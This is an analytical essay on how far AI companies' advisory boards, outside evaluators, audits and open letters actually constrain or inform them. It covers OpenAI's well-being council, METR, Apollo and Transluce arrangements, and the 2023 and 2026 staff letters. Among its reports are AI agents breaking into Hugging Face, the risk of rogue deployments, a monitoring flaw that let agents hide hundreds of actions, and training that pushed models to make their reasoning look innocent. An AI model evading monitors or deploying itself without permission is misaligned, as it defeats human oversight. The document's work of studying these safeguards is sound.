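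Investors disliked the plan for a different reason. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business. In the same week, it shut down Sora, its video generator. Management was cutting back on consumer products generally, so the erotic mode might have been dropped even if the council had liked it.

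Some employees also told the company that users might become compulsive, look for increasingly extreme content or neglect real relationships, according to the Journal. Others asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project.

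OpenAI had so many other reasons to shelve the plan that its decision is poor evidence of the council's influence. Suppose a company that ignores its advisers would have shelved the plan with probability 0.8 because of the other problems, and a company that listens to them would have done so with probability 0.95. The decision is then only about 1.2 times as likely if OpenAI listened as if it did not.

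The reason OpenAI gave is better evidence. OpenAI said it wanted to research emotional attachment, the subject of the council's first objection, when it could have mentioned only the age checks or other priorities, as it had earlier in March. The advisers may have persuaded managers that the question was important. But employees had raised similar concerns, and research into a risk is a convenient explanation for a company that has dropped a product for commercial reasons.

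Publicity may have given the council's advice more weight. OpenAI could ignore a private warning with few consequences. After newspapers printed the words "sexy suicide coach", going ahead would have meant launching a product that the company's own experts had publicly linked to suicide, while lawyers for bereaved families were collecting evidence. The indefinite halt came soon after the Journal's report, which fits this explanation, but investors' objections and the technical problems could also explain the timing.

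### What the unanimous opposition proves

A refusal from people whom the company chose, and who may want to keep their seats, is stronger evidence than their approval would have been, as with the lenient reviewers in the earlier calculation. If all eight told OpenAI that they opposed its plan, they very probably did.

The membership makes this more convincing. Przybylski's research found only a tiny association between teenagers' screen time and well-being, and he has often criticised alarm about new technology. If he was still on the council in January, as the reports of eight members imply, the opposition included someone sceptical of claims that technology harms people.

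It is less certain that the members were right. They all relied on OpenAI's briefing, and there was almost no long-term evidence about erotic chatbots. Pressure to please the company can't explain why they all said no, but fear for their reputations might. Several study children or adolescents, and approving an erotic chatbot could have damaged their standing among colleagues, hospitals and funders.

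Even a correct warning about harm doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have launched the feature. Psychologists can estimate how many adults would become dependent on it, but they have no special authority over how much risk an adult should be free to take for pleasure or companionship. That was the point of Altman's remark about moral police. His argument for treating adults like adults doesn't answer the second objection, that the software would also treat millions of children like adults.

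OpenAI also had no duty to obey, because it had reserved the decision for itself from the first day.

### The case for boards that only advise

Giving an advisory board a veto might not improve its advice. Managers take less risk in showing a half-finished plan to advisers who can't block a launch, so they can ask early what is wrong with it. If the advisers could block the launch, managers might wait until they had polished the plan and prepared their arguments, when changes would be harder to make.

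Advisory boards can also help without a veto, because many useful questions don't have a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI credits individual council members with helping it decide which parental controls to build first and with making its messages to families more caring. This is the company's own account, and the changes were modest, but parents who receive these messages benefit from them.

Schuett and colleagues describe other work a board could do without the power to block a release. It could question a company's research priorities, advise on partnerships with armed forces, or interpret a vague principle such as "be socially beneficial" in a particular case. It could also be a contact point for employees who want to report a safety problem but fear their manager. They mention that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, an internal body, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the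 company's system for predicting protein shapes.

Leaving the decision with managers also makes it clear whom to blame. A part-time panel of professors doesn't run the product, answer customers or appear in court when something goes wrong. If the panel had a veto, executives could present each approval as the experts' decision.

This argument depends on managers having to answer for their choice, which they can only do if people know what advice they received. If an adviser's warning stays secret, the company can go ahead without explaining why it disagreed. Axon's managers had to defend themselves within days because their advisory board spoke up. At OpenAI, almost nobody outside the company knew for about two months that the managers had anything to defend.

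### The charge that boards are for show

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses principles or ethics boards mainly to improve its image. The accusation is hard to prove because a sincere company might announce the same board of famous people as a cynical one.

The history of OpenAI's council gives critics some support. The company published the members' names and qualifications on the first day, gaining whatever public trust came with them. It did not publish their opposition to its plan, which a newspaper revealed about two months after the briefing. If a company advertises its advisers but keeps their criticism private, the public gets a flattering picture of their relationship even when everything the company says is true.

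OpenAI introduced the well-being council a few hours before Altman announced erotica, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the council was meant to soften the reaction. Altman's post surprised his staff, so the people who prepared the council's announcement may not have known it was coming. It is more troubling that he announced the erotic mode, with a launch month, before the council had discussed it. By January, the members were commenting on a promise the chief executive had already made to the public, rather than helping OpenAI decide whether to offer erotic chats.

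OpenAI chose advisers who were willing to oppose it and told them about a plan they were likely to criticise, which counts against the charge that the board was only for show. It could have picked more compliant experts or limited the meetings to harmless subjects. But it may have expected less opposition, since it already knew many of the advisers from friendlier discussions about parental controls.

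OpenAI has continued to set up advisory groups. In September 2026 it introduced the *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, after an unreleased model had solved a large number of open problems. OpenAI calls the group "independent", a word it didn't use when announcing the well-being council, and wants it to guide how the company reviews and communicates mathematical results. The group may well do this better than OpenAI's staff would alone. But OpenAI probably gives up little by following advice on how to present a proof, so the group's influence won't really be tested until it asks the company to hold back a result or product that OpenAI is eager to announce.

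## How independent are outside evaluators and auditors?

Outside evaluators usually write their own conclusions, but the AI developer decides what they can see, whom they can interview and how much of their evidence they can publish. Their terms improved during 2026, and some refuse payment. But they still depend on the developer to give them access and to invite them back.

### What the contract settles

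An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model must first sign a contract with its developer. If the evaluator then finds that a biology model's safeguards fail one time in ten, the terms of that contract determine whether anyone else outside the company hears about it.

Some clauses in an evaluator's contract determine whether the evaluator can find a fault. They cover who picks the team, who pays it, which models and records it can examine, and how many weeks it has. Other clauses determine what happens to the findings. A confidentiality clause lists what the team must keep secret, and publication review lets the company check, redact or block the report. The contract also determines whether the evaluator can tell readers that the company refused a request or removed a passage. Without that right, readers can't tell whether a report has few findings because the evaluator found little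 or because it had to leave most of them out.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from contracts OpenAI had used for pre-release tests. One extract requires the evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on the work. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract both count as confidential. An evaluator might therefore have broken the contract by explaining how OpenAI had blocked its report.

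Another extract is less restrictive. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the model, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years. Publishing on these terms helps other researchers but comes too late to inform anyone about a release.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some evaluators decline the payment, and those who accept it may still hope for another contract.

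These contracts did produce published criticism that had an effect. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst an attacker could do with the model. OpenAI changed its tests in response to their comments. It also recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could judge both sides.

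Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a benchmark arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests run by governments.

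### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it model access and tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model), which it also uses for its own research. It therefore has no fee to lose by criticising a developer, but it could lose access and tokens it needs.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of this kind of work. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company sent METR an unredacted draft of the argument, a critique by one of its own teams and samples of test data. The review took about ten weeks.

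METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator without the right to ask follow-up questions would have relied on the first answer.

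METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview provides little evidence that the company's answers were accurate.

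Because both sides had signed a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR considered this review reasonable given what it had seen, and had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets rather than approve the conclusions. METR also found the redactions in Anthropic's own report small, clearly marked and justified on balance. METR could not publish the answers to its checklist.

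An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR published both numbers. A reader who saw only the final version would have underestimated how much the outside review had improved Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's May 2026 review, which covered Anthropic's staff survey, but again redacted nothing. Its restraint means more here because METR's first review was mostly favourable and gave it little reason to interfere. In the May review, METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic let it publish that. But METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was very low, so neither shows what Anthropic would do if METR found that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use.

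Anthropic's current policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports firmer rights. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The company may redact the copy of the report they receive only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

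The rule on financial dependence is looser. Anthropic says it would not choose, for example, a team that relies "entirely" on continued work with AI developers for its income, standing and success. An evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could arguably still qualify, although other professions see a threat to independence when a single client provides 10 or 15%.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

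METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what unpublished information could appear in public. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication and could comment, but METR decided what to change.

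This improved on the contracts OpenAI had published six months earlier. The report also covered whole companies, including models the public can't use, and was not tied to any launch date. METR intended to repeat the exercise late in the year.

To get the companies to take part, however, METR let them leave silently at any time before they had approved the use of their information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others left. This can create a selection effect even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose ten companies join and three have a serious problem. If each of those three has a 50% chance of leaving and the others all stay, an average of 8.5 companies will remain, including 1.5 with a serious problem. The share with a serious problem then appears to be about 18% instead of 30%.

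The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR was unusually open about the steps it took to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the risk. METR stands by its conclusions but gives its working relationships as part of the reason for leaving out these claims, which any careful writer might have cut.

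### Evaluators move inside the companies

Remote access to a model doesn't show an evaluator how staff monitor it, so during 2026 evaluators began working on the companies' premises. The early visits were short. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. They were first given two days on site and later returned, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

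Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI escorted them and supplied computers that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

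OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose what it had redacted. These redaction terms were worse than those of the Frontier Risk Report, although the access was deeper. The companies have a reason to be careful. CNA mentions their fear that an evaluator's staff could take trade secrets to a rival, and staff who have seen a company's code know more of its secrets than those who have only questioned its model.

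In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's evaluators are METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats. METR worked inside the company to produce a partly redacted report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Each has a different task.

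Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether the models do so in demanding tests or in everyday internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader METR study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.

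Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. According to ITPro, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. The blogger Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests at least that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI.

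Four favourable reports from these organisations would not be four independent findings that OpenAI's models are safe, because each would address a different question and all would rely partly on records that OpenAI keeps and selects. A gap in those records could therefore mislead more than one of the organisations.

### What Apollo and Transluce agreed to

Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

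Suppose 10 of 200 employees know that a safety test went wrong. If Apollo interviewed 20 employees at random, it would have a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If OpenAI chose the 20, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and Apollo might not know which. The selection could miss all ten even if OpenAI isn't hiding anything, because managers may nominate the people who ran the official tests. An open invitation to all 200 could work better than random selection, because people with something to report could come forward, but they are unlikely to do so if Apollo has to tell their employer first.

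Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless Apollo can prove it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls attestation. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's attestation or evidence such as the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

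The attestation rule protects OpenAI from published rumours and honest misunderstandings, and engineers may talk more freely if a casual remark can't appear in a report under their employer's name. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents. Readers also learn little from a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm something unless Apollo can describe the subject.

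Apollo's terms on redaction are clearer than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

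Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement between a company and an evaluator in more detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

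OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions, though Transluce has editorial control and can say so if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The most serious limit is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This matters because Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the July attack came from models that were still experimental.

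But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can raise disputes with the committee directly. This is valuable because the committee otherwise depends mainly on management for its information. The public must still rely on the committee, whose proceedings are confidential, to act on anything Transluce can't publish.

| Arrangement | What the company controlled before publication | Could the evaluator disclose redactions? |
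|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract extracts (2025) | Written approval of most publications | No such right in the extracts |
| METR's first review of Anthropic (2025) | Review of the text; Anthropic made no changes | There were none to disclose |
| Frontier Risk Report (2026) | Use of its own unpublished information, but not the report | Yes; METR did so only if they were highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer 2026) | Redactions to a broad summary | No |
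| Apollo at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Redactions, and attestation of what employees said | Can explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | If they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### Is this "employee-like access"?

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. An ordinary employee can talk to any colleague, follow the company's Slack channels and stay for years. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the US public broadcaster NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

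In October, METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, for experiments on unreleased models. It wanted access comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. The second objection seems weaker, because an evaluator who studies training runs needs different records from one who reviews tests. But a company that negotiates with each evaluator separately can also offer each one the least that evaluator will accept.

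Former OpenAI safety researchers were critical too. The company had recently fired three who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, reportedly over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the evaluators' technical contact. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and said colleagues had no good answer when asked why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

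The three dismissed employees had reason to resent OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms support their description on this point. The dismissals may also affect the evaluators' work, since employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders may say less in interviews, even approved ones.

OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both replies are reasonable defences of a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. OpenAI's announcement refers to a different commitment, the White House accord.

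What evaluators examine matters as much as how deep their access is. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document from two months earlier, in September, in which OpenAI asked for something close to this. It wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, including whether the team had kept to the conditions in them. Evaluators with that task might have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI interpreted its own rule and then found that it had complied. Transluce may come closer to such a check in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment that covers how test results inform release decisions.

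Under its policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were right.

### Minimum conditions and proposals for audits

An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators can reduce this problem by agreeing on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

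A shared standard lets readers compare reports by checking each one against the same list, instead of guessing what a contract omitted. But while the standard is voluntary, a developer can look for an evaluator that ignores it. Its effect therefore depends on whether readers, investors or governments learn to distrust reports that don't meet it.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing whole companies rather than only evaluating their models. It is the founding proposal of AVERI, an institute that Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research, the paper has 47 co-authors and defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of limited duration. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tried to deceive them.

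The levels are useful because "audited" could describe either a two-day visit or a year of unrestricted access. With a stated level, readers know how much deception the auditor could have detected. A company would gain from describing a shallow audit as a deep one, so the level has to be assigned honestly. Some of the co-authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might carry out these audits and so have an interest in creating demand for them. That isn't a reason to reject the proposal, since these people also know best what companies withhold.

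OpenAI's September document describes the arrangement from the developer's side. It says a safety case consists of safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of a case according to their expertise, and wants some of them to attack the safeguards with partial knowledge of how those safeguards work.

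The document also asks evaluators to give companies time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers commonly do this because attackers could use a weakness published before the company fixes it. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about poor judgment, such as a manager ignoring a warning, because publishing it can't help an attacker. A fixed deadline would give the company time to repair a fault without letting it postpone publication indefinitely.

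OpenAI's November protocols, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods matter because the field is small and an evaluator may hope for a job at the company under review.

### What the rules require

Governments have started to ask for outside assessment, but they mostly leave the developer to choose the assessor.

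The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models, in addition to its own tests. This evaluation is part of the risk assessment the developer must complete before putting a model on the market. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

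The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search, and a call could fail because its terms are unattractive.

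Under the EU code, the developer selects the evaluator, and the code doesn't provide a common fund or another independent source of payment. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more accurate when the polluting plants could no longer choose and pay them. The EU code does protect evaluators by forbidding the developer to store or analyse the evaluator's test questions or the model's answers without permission.

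The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. As with credit ratings, there was a risk that developers with several approved bodies to choose from would prefer the most lenient. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency from 2027 and follow rules on conflicts of interest. It would also have given the public a way to report bad auditors, but it wouldn't have required developers to hire an auditor.

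The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in late September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presented its four November agreements as part of keeping its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted by ITPro. Zvi considers OpenAI's claim plausible. If he is right, a company can satisfy the accord with evaluators it chose, on subjects it agreed to, and without any published results about the models that only its own staff can use.

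## What does an open letter or consensus statement show?

An open letter shows that the people who signed it were willing to sign, but not how many others disagree, because those who disagree leave their names off. If 300 researchers sign a petition against releasing a model, the list contains only supporters whether the organisers approached 400 people or 40,000, and organisers rarely publish how many they approached.

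### Three claims a list of names might support

A few signatures are enough to show that some informed people hold a view. Showing that most informed people hold it requires a defined group and some way of counting the members who disagree. Whether the signatures are evidence that the view is correct depends on what the signers know and whether they would have signed even if it were wrong.

If nobody signs without agreeing, then

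share who sign = share who agree × share of those who agree who also sign.

If 4% of a company's staff sign a petition, at least 4% agree with it, but a reader can infer almost nothing about the majority who didn't sign. The same 4% could result if 5% agreed and four in five of them signed, or if 80% agreed and only one in twenty of them signed because the others were busy or never heard about it.

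Letters with very different aims can both attract impressive lists of signatories. In July 2026, a letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, appeared in the same weeks as a petition for tools to control the pace of AI development. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed the open-weights letter. Anthropic is large enough for readers to notice its absence, but they can't tell when a researcher they have never heard of is missing.

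### The OpenAI staff letter of 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. The following Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. By the end of that day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The total number of staff is known, so if the count is right, 97% signed. The main question is how many signed despite disagreeing with the letter.

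The OpenAI employees who signed the open letter threatening to leave had a financial reason to do so. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The deal was expected to close as early as the next month, and Altman's firing put it in doubt. One anonymous employee admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. An anonymous former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". Business Insider reported both remarks, which DailyAI relayed in *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

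Employees also faced social pressure to sign. Business Insider reported that long-serving employees with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign it. The pressure probably grew as more people signed, because missing names became easier to notice. By the end only 23 employees had not signed, and Altman could have worked out who they were if he returned. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of support than the first few hundred.

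The effect of pressure depends on how many of the people who disagreed with the letter gave in and signed it. The table assumes that everyone who agreed with the letter signed it.

| Share of those who disagreed who signed anyway | Share of all staff who really agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 40% |

Supporters would have been a minority only if more than 94% of the people who disagreed had signed anyway. That is possible if employees are frightened, but it would take extraordinary pressure.

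There is also direct evidence of sincere support. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote publicly that everyone at OpenAI was "united". Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever's signature is especially interesting because he knew the board's reasons, but he may have regretted the damage the dismissal caused without thinking the reasons were false.

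The letter is good evidence that most employees wanted Altman back, but it doesn't show how much of that was loyalty to him and how much was concern about their shares. It is poor evidence that the directors were wrong, because the signers, by their own account, had received no written evidence for the board's allegations that they could judge. OpenAI had also put a nonprofit board in charge partly to stop financial interests from deciding such questions.

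The staff's agreement about Altman also didn't mean they agreed about safety. In *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) contrasted the unity OpenAI's staff had shown in November with the turmoil at the company six months later, after it had dissolved its Superalignment team.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

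Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their signatures leave little doubt that some of the people who know most about unreleased models are worried about the consequences of those models.

#### Who signed

The signers describe themselves as employees of "frontier AI companies", a loose category. According to a copy of the launch-day list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*, 533 of the first 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A few worked at Microsoft, Amazon and smaller companies. Many were researchers, but the list also includes a recruiter, several salespeople and a consultant to Anthropic.

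Of the 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives a later total of 1,273 "verified" signatories but doesn't explain how the organisers checked them. Readers can look up named signers themselves but have to rely on the organisers to vouch for anonymous ones. These checks matter because an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development at first listed people who had not signed it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But anonymity also allows people who fear their manager's reaction to sign, and they may have the most to tell.

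thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the evening of the first day. It was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% of the three workforces together. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and are approximate. The Google figure is the least reliable, because it compares signers from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone. Google has more than 180,000 employees, and its 199 signers are about 0.1% of them.

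The petition was only a day old, so the low shares don't show that the other 96% disagreed, and the later growth to more than 1,300 signatures doesn't show that a majority agreed. thezvi notes that a much larger share of the most prominent employees signed. These employees may know more about the danger, but the organisers also seem to have focused on them. A company that wanted to know what its staff thought could hold a secret ballot with a "no" option.

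#### What the companies' endorsements add

Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its chief executive had signed it. OpenAI's response was vaguer. It said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so OpenAI's endorsement is not an independent assessment of the proposal. The endorsements also affect how to interpret employees' signatures, since it takes much less courage to sign a petition that the chief executive has signed than one the company opposes.

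The companies will find it harder to lobby against such tools after publicly asking for them. But the request required little of them at the time, because each company could support a slowdown that applied to everyone without promising to slow down alone. Companies in the lead might even benefit if a common limit kept rivals from catching up.

The employees' financial interests are less clear than in 2023. Many own shares that could lose value if their company had to slow down, which makes it more likely that they signed out of genuine concern. The petition came out days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so many may also have signed in response to the same attack. But the attack was also evidence that developers can lose control of their models.

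### How vague wording wins signatures

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees want to slow AI development now, 300 would want to if a warning sign appeared, 400 want the option but doubt they would ever use it, and 200 are opposed. A petition to slow down now could get at most 100 signatures, while a petition for the ability to slow down could get 800 from people who disagree about whether to use it.

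The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" show a similar range of opinions. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. An OpenAI colleague who also signed opposes stopping. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, wants the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

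Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, went through the petition clause by clause. He argued that "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking out of their test environments or future ones replacing humanity. He would have asked outright for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agrees with Soares about the danger but defends the wording, because the word "stop" would have driven many signers away. Both are probably right. The vague wording helped the petition get politicians' attention, but it also made it harder to tell what AI researchers believe.

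It also makes the petition easy to overstate. In the think tank IFP's summary, the petition's first claim is that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signers wrote only that the companies "believe they could be close" to automating it. Someone who doubts the companies are right could sign the original sentence but not the summary.

The best-known example of brevity making agreement easier is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

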